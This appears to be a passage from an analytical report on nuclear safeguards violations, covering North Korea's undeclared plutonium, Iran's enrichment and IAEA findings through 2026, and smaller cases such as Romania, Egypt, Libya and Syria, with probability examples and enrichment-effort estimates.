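North Korea offered explanations for some of the inconsistencies. It said that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of them. But they could not account for the evidence from the glove boxes, because the 1975 experiment had taken place in a different building and uneven irradiation does not affect how fast plutonium-241 decays. North Korea supplied few of the operating records that might have supported its account.

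### Grams or kilograms?

The samples could not show how much plutonium was undeclared, because the ratio of americium to plutonium is the same in a speck as in a kilogram. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that in January 1993 IAEA officials told the North Koreans the undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms".

Inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have processed extra fuel from the old research reactor, which would have produced a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have taken more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have produced several kilograms.

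Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an analyst began with a 60 per cent chance that the declaration was true, a 20 per cent chance that North Korea was hiding grams of plutonium, and a 20 per cent chance that it was hiding kilograms. Suppose also that either kind of concealment would produce samples like these 90 per cent of the time, and a true declaration only 1 per cent of the time. The samples would then reduce the chance of a true declaration to less than 2 per cent and raise the other two chances to about 49 per cent each. The analyst would be almost certain that North Korea had lied, but no better able to say whether it had enough plutonium for a bomb.

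To estimate how much plutonium North Korea could have, analysts studied the reactor's history. It had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough for operators to unload between half and all of the fuel. Albright estimates that each tonne of fuel then held about 0.285 kilograms of plutonium, so half the core (25 tonnes) would have contained about 7 kilograms and the full core about 14. The CIA concluded that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons. North Korea said that nearly all the original fuel was still in the reactor. Albright warned that outside estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the danger.

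Waste offered a better way to measure the missing plutonium, since processing half a reactor's fuel leaves far more waste than processing 70 rods. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might have stored it. One had the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste sites at Soviet-supplied reactors, but later pictures showed it covered with soil and landscaping. The other was a two-storey building near the plutonium plant, and someone had later piled earth around its lower floor. Trenches, possibly for pipes, had once connected this building to the plant. According to an American official, the North Koreans camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began.

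The buried ground floor was better evidence of intent than the samples were. Poor record-keeping could explain a failure to declare a few extra experiments, but not the burial of part of a building.

### The demand for a special inspection

Inspectors had visited the half-buried building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen only one storey. When they asked to return and take samples from the basement, North Korea withdrew its invitation to visit any site. It said both places were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and it objected that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. Blix replied that the IAEA cared only about the spaces under the floor, and his officials later offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

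North Korea still refused, which was more revealing than its first refusal because the agency had by then answered its main objection.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection, which the agency had never used to enter an undeclared site. Its Board supported him on 25 February and asked for a report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Almost three weeks later, on 1 April, the Board formally found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The finding rested on North Korea's refusal of access, so the Board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing.

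North Korea blamed the crisis on American hostility and the agency's bias. The United States and South Korea had decided to resume the Team Spirit exercise in 1993, a decision the American ambassador in Seoul called "one of the biggest mistakes" of US policy towards Korea. The exercise may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but it could not have caused plutonium separations that had ended by 1991.

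The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

### The fuel rods of 1994

In spring 1994 North Korea had a chance to clear itself. It was about to unload the 5-megawatt reactor, and the IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core. Measurements would show whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or whether operators had replaced it in 1989.

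North Korea refused, and offered instead to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but by then nobody would know where in the reactor each one had been. It had said that unloading would take two months, but it removed almost all the fuel in less than one, and the evidence was lost.

The false declaration most obviously suggests that North Korea had something to hide, but it may also have benefited from doubt about whether it had a bomb. A poor and isolated country might have wanted its enemies to think it had one even if it did not, and a clean inspection result would have ended its best source of bargaining power. Both explanations imply that North Korea wanted others to take its nuclear capability seriously, but only the first requires it to have hidden kilograms of plutonium.

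The unloaded rods were a much larger danger than the disputed material because they contained an estimated 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The United States sought UN sanctions, North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war, and the Pentagon prepared options for sending 50,000 more troops. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and arranged a freeze.

### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. According to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006), North Korea would keep its reactor and plutonium plant shut under constant IAEA monitoring, stop building the two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle all of these facilities. In return, an American-led group would build two power reactors less suited to making weapons, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the new reactors were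 ready. Both countries would also move towards normal diplomatic relations.

The deal deferred the IAEA's inquiries into North Korea's past plutonium production, the issue that had started the crisis, as GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, noted. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years. In his view, the United States had decided that it could live with uncertainty about the old plutonium but not with the production of more.

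By that measure, the freeze succeeded while it lasted. Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) estimated that without the freeze, North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. But the deal did not provide for regular checks elsewhere in the country for a weapons laboratory or a hidden uranium enrichment plant.

Suspicions about other sites were sometimes wrong. In 1998 American officials worried that an underground facility might be nuclear. North Korea let inspectors in, and they found that it was not nuclear, according to the Arms Control Association.

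### Was enrichment cheating or insurance?

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which would give it a route to a bomb that did not need the frozen plutonium. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* reports that the agencies thought the effort had probably begun in the late 1990s. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in October. The Americans said the officials admitted to the programme, but North Korea later said it had only claimed a right to one.

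The George W. Bush administration, which had disliked the Agreed Framework from the start, treated the programme as proof that North Korea had been cheating, and the oil shipments stopped. Within weeks North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. It left the NPT in January 2003.

In *Did North Korea Cheat?*, the journalist Selig Harrison (2005) argued that Washington had exaggerated North Korea's uranium program. In November 2002 the CIA had told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Harrison could trace only purchasing efforts that were much too small for such a plant. In 1999 North Korea had tried to buy two frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuges, but a production plant would have needed hundreds. He thought North Korea might have wanted only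 low-enriched fuel for the promised power reactors. He still accepted that it had technically broken the deal, because the deal reaffirmed an earlier agreement between the two Koreas not to have enrichment facilities.

Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the Agreed Framework, and Mitchell Reiss, who had helped to run the reactor project, both had good reason to defend the agreement. In a joint reply, they rejected virtually every point Harrison made, according to Talking Points Memo.

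Later evidence partly supported each side. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) recounts how American officials conceded that year that their information on the enrichment programme was sketchy. But in September 2009 North Korea told the UN that it was in the final stages of enriching uranium. Hecker thought this was possible only if work had begun long before 2009, though he still believed that North Korea had never developed enrichment on an industrial scale. In November 2010 North Korea revealed an enrichment facility whose progress surprised many analysts, according to Farley (2010). The facility showed that the effort had been serious, but not how far it had advanced by 2002.

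North Korea's reason for starting enrichment is harder to establish. Hecker emphasises that the United States fell behind on its commitments almost from the beginning. Congress failed to fund important provisions, and the new reactors ran late. He cites two other specialists who think North Korea cared most about the promise of normal relations, while Washington treated the deal mainly as a way to stop plutonium production. On this account, North Korea pursued enrichment in case the deal failed.

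The dates are consistent with both explanations. A government that had always meant to cheat could have started in the late 1990s, once the plutonium route was closed, and so could one that had lost faith in American promises. The known purchases fit the insurance explanation slightly better, because they were small in 1999 and much larger by 2003, when European and Egyptian authorities blocked the first part of an order for 200 tons of aluminium tubes. But there may have been other purchases that foreigners did not detect. The two motives may also have overlapped, since a leader who secretly buys insurance against a deal is also preparing to break it, and may not have decided which he is doing.

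The American response to evidence of enrichment, the lesser breach, had a clearer effect. It removed the restraint on a greater danger, the plutonium that the Agreed Framework had kept in a storage pond. Enrichment might have supplied material for bombs later, but the plutonium already existed. When the deal collapsed, North Korea extracted it. The country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of slightly less than a kiloton, and a test in 2009 was somewhat larger. Both used plutonium devices. North Korea might have built a bomb anyway, but probably not so soon.

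### A defection already under way

The false declaration came before the withdrawal and the nuclear test, but the discrepancy exposed a programme that already existed. North Korea had separated the concealed plutonium between 1989 and 1991, while its safeguards agreement was overdue, and had carried out the explosives tests even earlier.

Some doubt remains about what the programme was for in 1992. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of IAEA inspections, says there was at first no definitive evidence of a weapons programme. Hecker thinks the explosives experiments leave little doubt that North Korea was pursuing a bomb, and they are hard to explain otherwise. North Korea had also asked China to share its atomic secrets in 1964. The inspectors had probably detected part of a weapons effort, whether or not North Korea's leaders had firmly decided to finish it.

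The discrepancy was much less useful as a forecast of the 2006 test. An analyst who knew in 1993 that North Korea had lied should have expected further concealment, and would have been right about enrichment. But that analyst might well not have expected North Korea to keep its reactor shut under inspection for eight years, or the deal to end as it did. Hecker estimated that North Korea had produced 40 to 60 kilograms of plutonium by 2010, of which only 2 to 10 dated from before 1994. So at least three quarters came from fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 or later, rather than from the material missing in 1992.

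The IAEA never verified North Korea's 1992 declaration. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but they could not verify nuclear material under that arrangement, and North Korea made them leave in April 2009. The agency never established whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

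## Was Iran breaking limits to build a bomb, to hedge or to bargain?

Unlike North Korea, Iran has neither left the NPT nor tested a nuclear weapon, although the IAEA has reported breaches of Iran's safeguards agreement since 2003. By June 2025 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, if enriched a little further. Iran may have been on its way to a bomb, or it may have been hedging, which means building the capacity for a bomb while postponing the decision to make one. It may also have been bargaining, by creating dangers it could offer to remove in return for sanctions relief.

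### What Iran hid before 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Inspectors visited them the following February, and by November 2003 the agency had found many failures by Iran, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes. Iran had imported uranium without declaring it and used some to test centrifuges and experiment with laser enrichment. Its scientists had also separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated in a research reactor. Iran had not declared several of the facilities where this work took place.

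In October 2003 France, Germany and Britain persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA's Board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. In August 2005, under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol.

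In March 2007 Iran also stopped following a rule that states must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it, and went back to an older rule that allowed later notice. The dispute seemed procedural. The IAEA's legal adviser thought that withholding reactor designs on the basis of the older rule was inconsistent with Iran's obligations, but found it hard to say that this alone amounted to non-compliance. In September 2009 Iran disclosed that it had been building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, and argued that the older rule had not yet required it to declare the plant. The Board criticised Iran but made no new finding of non-compliance.

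The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) examined whether Iran's undeclared work before 2003 was part of a bomb programme. The agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. Iran had developed detonators that could fire within a microsecond of one another. An implosion bomb needs such detonators, but they also have civilian and conventional military uses. Iranian scientists had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though their calculations were incomplete and fragmentary.

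Iran denied having a weapons programme, although it confirmed much of what the IAEA had learned about the organisations involved. Its conduct at Parchin, a military site, made the denial harder to believe. Satellite images indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000, possibly a chamber for testing explosives. After the IAEA asked to visit in February 2012, Iran altered the main building, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground. Inspectors who entered in 2015 found no cylinder, and their samples did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives.

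The IAEA found that Iran's weapons-related work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, according to USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009. American intelligence agencies had judged in 2007 that Iranian military bodies had been working to develop nuclear weapons, under government direction, until the autumn of 2003.

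An analyst who inferred from the undeclared uranium in 2003 that Iran had a weapons programme would therefore have been right. But a forecast that Iran would soon have a bomb would have been wrong, because it halted the coordinated effort within about 16 months of the exiles' announcement. Iran may have stopped partly because the effort had been exposed and partly because the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003.

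### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran to 202.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent and to one enrichment plant with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Iran also disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and it began applying the Additional Protocol again.

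Early in the deal, Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice exceeded the limit of 130 tonnes. In official reports, the IAEA, the European Union and the other governments in the deal nevertheless indicated that Iran was meeting its obligations until July 2019. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal more than a year earlier, on 8 May 2018, and restored American sanctions.

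Exactly one year after the withdrawal, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would reduce its own compliance. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The IAEA verifies that Iran has begun to exceed the deal's limits |
| January 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol and ends the extra monitoring under the deal |
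| April 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 60 per cent |
| June 2022 | After a critical Board resolution, the IAEA removes its monitoring equipment under the deal at Iran's request |
| November 2024 | After another resolution, Iran says it is starting up several thousand advanced centrifuges |
| June 2025 | Iran has 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 per cent |

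The final stockpile, as estimated in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), was nearly 49 times the deal's limit. Iran was also enriching at three plants instead of one and using several faster types of centrifuge.

It is debatable whether Iran was violating the deal. Its paragraph 26 records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The US government accepted that the terms allowed this, but Britain, France and Germany did not.

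### Announced enrichment and unexplained particles

Iran announced its steps beyond the 2015 limits and described them as reversible, and its officials said they would return to full compliance if the other side did. Iran also enriched uranium in declared plants that inspectors continued to visit, and the IAEA had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In comments that the IAEA circulated, Iran pointed out that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to this level.

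The steps were only partly reversible. Iran could have diluted the uranium or shipped it abroad, but its engineers would have kept their experience with advanced centrifuges. After 2021 the IAEA also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and said it could not recover that information, so a future deal would have had to begin with an uncertain count.

The other dispute concerned uranium that Iran had never declared. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors sampled three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found particles of man-made uranium at each. A fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, had been extensively cleared. Iran eventually gave a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan, and the IAEA dropped that question in 2023. Iran suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the other sites.

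In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded that the three remaining locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were therefore mainly evidence of work that Iran had stopped two decades earlier. They did not show whether material or equipment from that programme still existed, and the Board wanted to know where it was.

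Iran's accounting for uranium metal shows how hard it was to determine its motives. In 2014 the IAEA re-examined an apparent discrepancy of several kilograms at a Tehran laboratory and judged it to be within the normal uncertainty of accounting and measurement. In 2022 inspectors checked metal and waste from the laboratory after Iran had dissolved them, and found another discrepancy. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024, which satisfied the agency, but withdrew the correction that October. Poor records might explain the discrepancy, but not why Iran withdrew a correction the IAEA had accepted.

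Iran may have had the same problem as Iraq in the 1990s. A truthful account of the old sites would probably have confirmed a weapons programme that Iran had always denied, and Iran had no assurance that confessing would bring sanctions relief. But Iran would also have stayed silent if it still had something to hide.

Contrary to the usual pattern, the more dangerous conduct in these two disputes was less clearly illegal. The particles weighed almost nothing, but they pointed to breaches of a binding safeguards agreement. Iran had some legal basis for abandoning the limits it broke by producing 60 per cent uranium, but that uranium was far too important militarily for this to count as a minor violation.

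### What 60 per cent enrichment does to the clock

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent uranium-235. For every 100 atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium contains about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238, uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains 67, and uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 11. Centrifuges have therefore removed nearly all the unwanted atoms by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent.

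Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of leftovers, then

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, which is 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. Suppose Iran made this from 60 per cent uranium and set the leftovers aside at 20 per cent. It would need 48.6 kilograms of feed and would have 20.8 kilograms left over. The work would be

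27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62 units

Starting from natural uranium would take about 5,360 units, so about 99 per cent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60 per cent enrichment. The table converts the work into time for a hypothetical plant that performs 5,000 units a year, roughly what the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed would perform at one unit each.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 in leftovers | Uranium needed | Work | Time |
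|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 0.7% | 838 kg | 1,460 units | 15 weeks |
| 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 260 units | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 units | 5 days |

Under the deal, Iran could keep only about a quarter of the 3.67 per cent enriched uranium it would have needed for one bomb. By June 2025, it had enough 60 per cent enriched uranium to make nine bombs by this method. (The IAEA's figure of ten comes from dividing all the uranium-235 in the stock by 25 kilograms, without allowing for what would be left behind during further enrichment.) Iran also had more and better centrifuges than the hypothetical plant, although its engineers would have needed some time to rearrange them.

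These times cover only the enrichment. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it and build a working explosive around it, and its known research on those tasks was old and incomplete. But a small weapons workshop is much harder to watch than an enrichment plant, and with only days of enrichment left, inspectors might not have noticed a breakout in time for anyone to respond.

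### From the 2025 finding to the present

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. It based this on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material, not on its 60 per cent enrichment. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. This finding used the clause that lets the Board act without proving what a state intended. Iran replied the same day that it would open a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". Inspectors planned to visit this plant, at Isfahan, on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

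The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could resume. By then Britain, France and Germany, citing Iran's excess enrichment, had begun the procedure for restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. The sanctions returned at the end of September. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would not leave the NPT in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. In November, after the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

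On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections have since almost stopped, except at the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and which inspectors last visited in mid-September.

The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China have vetoes. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, but has not been able to check. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether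 it contained nuclear material.

In the spring of 2026, American and Iranian officials said that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, said that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but the vehicles could have been there for many reasons.

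### The case for a bomb

The best evidence that Iran wanted a bomb is that it had already worked on one and then cleared sites before inspectors could examine them. Its uranium enriched to 60 per cent also had no obvious civilian use, since the Bushehr reactor uses fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent and Tehran's research reactor uses 20 per cent fuel. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

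In official statements since 2007, the United States has consistently said that Iran had not decided to build nuclear weapons. For four years Iran enriched uranium no further than 60 per cent, in plants that inspectors were visiting, when it could have reached 90 per cent in days. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours heavy pressure on Iran, nevertheless states that the American and Israeli strikes prevented Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons.

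Suppose an analyst starts by giving each of the three readings a one-third chance, and assumes that a government set on a bomb would pause like this 10 per cent of the time, a hedging government 60 per cent and a bargaining government 50 per cent. After the pause, the analyst would lower the chance that Iran was set on a bomb to 8 per cent, and raise hedging to 50 per cent and bargaining to 42 per cent.

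The result depends on why a government set on a bomb might pause. A single weapon would be a poor deterrent, so Iran might have wanted material for several before it risked being attacked. If that made a pause 30 per cent likely for a government set on a bomb, the probability that Iran was set on one would fall only to 21 per cent. In either case, the pause barely helps distinguish hedging from bargaining.

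### The case for hedging

Hedging explains why Iran came so close to weapons material and then stopped. It also fits the longer record, in which Iran ended its coordinated weapons work in 2003 but kept some of the scientists' skills and went on building centrifuges under sanctions. In November 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). A government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb would say this, but a government starting a negotiation might say it too.

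The hedging reading is hard to test because it fits almost anything Iran might do short of building a bomb. It fits even the 2015 deal, under which Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and disabled a reactor, because some of the deal's limits were temporary and Iran's engineers kept their knowledge. To make the reading useful for forecasting, its proponents have to specify an offer that a hedging Iran would refuse, such as generous and lasting sanctions relief in return for giving up enrichment altogether.

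### The case for bargaining

Bargaining best explains the timing. Iran kept to the deal for a year after the United States left, then exceeded its limits in stages, leaving the other governments time to respond after each one. Later it often escalated soon after the Board criticised it, as in 2022, 2024 and 2025. A government rushing to build a bomb would have had little reason to wait for Board meetings.

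These moves may have been retaliation more than bargaining, since a government can try to deter criticism without seriously hoping for a deal. They also hurt Iran, because the European governments used its excess enrichment as their reason for bringing back the UN sanctions that the enrichment was supposedly meant to help remove. Bargaining also does not explain the old sites well. Answering questions about them would have been an easy concession, unless the truth was as damaging as Iran seems to have feared.

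Hedging and bargaining are also difficult to separate because they require the same equipment. Other governments will make concessions to remove a nuclear capability only if they believe it is real, and if they refuse, Iran still has the capability. Iran's leaders could therefore approve 60 per cent enrichment without agreeing on its purpose. The evidence fits a weapons programme until 2003 and a mixture of hedging and bargaining after 2019 better than it fits any single aim throughout.

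### Why the war leaves the question open

Negotiations might have helped to show whether Iran was breaking limits to build a bomb, to hedge or to bargain. A government that was bargaining would probably trade its uranium enriched to 60 per cent for sanctions relief, one that was hedging would probably insist on keeping the means to make more, and one set on a bomb would probably stall or cheat. The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general present to advise on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the second meeting.

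Iran's conduct since the strikes does little to show which reading is right, because it would keep inspectors out under all three. It might be hiding uranium for a bomb, saving access as a bargaining chip, or trying not to show its enemies what survived. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme. The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances, which is a strong legal argument but does not show what Iran intends.

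The attacks may also have changed Iran's intentions. In September a member of parliament proposed leaving the NPT, arguing that membership now only harmed Iran. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that senior officials had ruled this out, and added that he thought Iran should leave once it had a nuclear weapon, the Egyptian newspaper Veto reported in *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). Neither man speaks for the government, but they were arguing about how Iran should respond to being bombed, a question it did not face when it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

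Iran will be difficult to place in a count of how often safeguards breaches lead to a bomb, whether or not it builds one. If it does so in the next few years, it may have intended to all along, or the attacks may have persuaded it that it needed a bomb. If it never does, the attacks may have stopped it, or it may never have decided to build one.

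## How often did safeguards breaches lead to a bomb?

Between 1991 and 2011, the IAEA's Board found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only North Korea built a weapon. Iran's case is still open, but most other safeguards cases are old enough to judge. The Board also discussed serious breaches by South Korea and Egypt but did not find either in non-compliance. The answer changes a great deal if we count weapons programmes instead of finished weapons, and it depends on how each breach reached the Board.

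### Small experiments in Romania, South Korea and Egypt

In April 1992, during a reorganisation of Romania's nuclear research institute at Piteşti, staff found about 100 milligrams of undeclared plutonium. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, writes that Romania had separated the plutonium in 1985, under the Communist leader Nicolae Ceauşescu. Romania had asked the IAEA to exempt a small quantity of spent reactor fuel from safeguards, and its scientists then used the fuel for plutonium experiments. The amount was one eighty-thousandth of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for a bomb.

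Romania's new government reported the discovery itself and invited inspectors, who confirmed it in May. In June the Board accepted that this was non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes". Mohamed ElBaradei, then an adviser at the IAEA, thought the new government mainly wanted to discredit Ceauşescu further.

South Korea's breaches were more varied. Between 1979 and 1981, scientists tested whether a chemical process could enrich uranium to 3 per cent. In the early 1980s, they irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a Seoul research reactor and studied how to separate the plutonium. In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, then stopped and dismantled the equipment. The government disclosed the laser work in August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under an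 Additional Protocol. It said the scientists had done all these experiments without its knowledge or authorisation.

Before the disclosure, South Korea had refused in 1999 to acknowledge the plutonium work, and in 2002 and 2003 it turned down requests to visit its laser centre. Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when the case arose, wrote in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that some of South Korea's early actions could look like attempts to conceal past failures. The country had also once pursued nuclear weapons and given up under American pressure (Kerr 2019, *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*), so an analyst in 2004 had some reason to worry. But inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. South Korea dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body, and the IAEA concluded in its report for 2007 that all the country's nuclear material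 was in peaceful use.

The Egyptian case began when IAEA staff read scientific publications describing work that Egypt had never declared. Egypt turned out to have 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (used to make uranium metal or enrichment feed), 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories.

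Egypt said it had not understood that its obligations covered small quantities used in research. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian and was by then the IAEA's director general, blamed sloppiness and neglect. He heard that officials had tried to delay the first inspection because they were embarrassed by how dirty the buildings were and wanted to clean them. Olli Heinonen, who worked on the case, accused the Egyptians of "cheating, lying, threatening". But Egypt's own Atomic Energy Authority had published some of the research, which a secret weapons project would be unlikely to do, and ElBaradei saw no evidence of such a project. Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same research centre in 2007 and 2008. Egypt suggested that contaminated transport containers had brought them in, but Heinonen still considered the matter unresolved in 2010.

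### Larger programmes in Libya, Syria and Taiwan

Libya worked for more than a decade on a secret enrichment programme. It bought nuclear material, centrifuge parts and weapon design documents from abroad, many of them through the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. According to Kerr, Libya was never able to produce a weapon. After months of talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up the programme, and the Americans shipped the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

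The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, three months after Gaddafi announced that the country would give up its nuclear weapons program, and commended Libya in the same resolution. As far as the Board's record shows, no smaller breach had given any warning, so a forecast based on minor violations would have missed the program.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor, not yet operating and containing no nuclear material. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had razed the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli bombs. It insisted that the building had been for missile production. ElBaradei sent a private appeal for cooperation to President Bashar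 al-Assad through a Syrian businessman. In his reply, Assad thanked ElBaradei for his efforts and, Findlay notes, did not deny that there had been a reactor.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building in Syria was "very likely" a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. An experienced inspector from another section thought this was technically impossible, but the safeguards department heard his case and overruled him. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month.

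Syria also committed a minor violation, but inspectors discovered it after the major one. Samples they took in 2008 from a small declared reactor in Damascus contained uranium particles from experiments Syria had not reported. The IAEA first reported the particles in June 2009, so an analyst waiting for a minor violation would have learned of this one almost two years after the bombing.

Kerr writes that Taiwan abandoned its pursuit of nuclear weapons under American pressure. Taiwan has a safeguards agreement but is not a member of the IAEA, and it is not among the eight cases Findlay examines. It therefore belongs on any list of weapons efforts but would be missing from a list of safeguards findings.

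### One bomb and about five programmes

| Country | Formal finding | Weapons programme | Weapon built | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Yes | No | The Gulf War and UN disarmament |
| Romania | 1992 | None established | No | The known experiment was over by the time a new government reported it |
| North Korea | 1993 | Yes | Yes, tested in 2006 | Nothing, though a deal froze plutonium production for eight years |
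| Libya | 2004 | Yes | No | A deal with Britain and the United States |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Yes, until 2003 | No | Iran halted the coordinated work after its exposure; Israel and the United States later bombed its enrichment plants |
| Syria | 2011 | Probable | No | Israeli bombing |
| South Korea | None | None found behind these experiments | No | Scientists had ended the experiments before the disclosure |
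| Egypt | None | No evidence of one | No | Egypt corrected its declarations |
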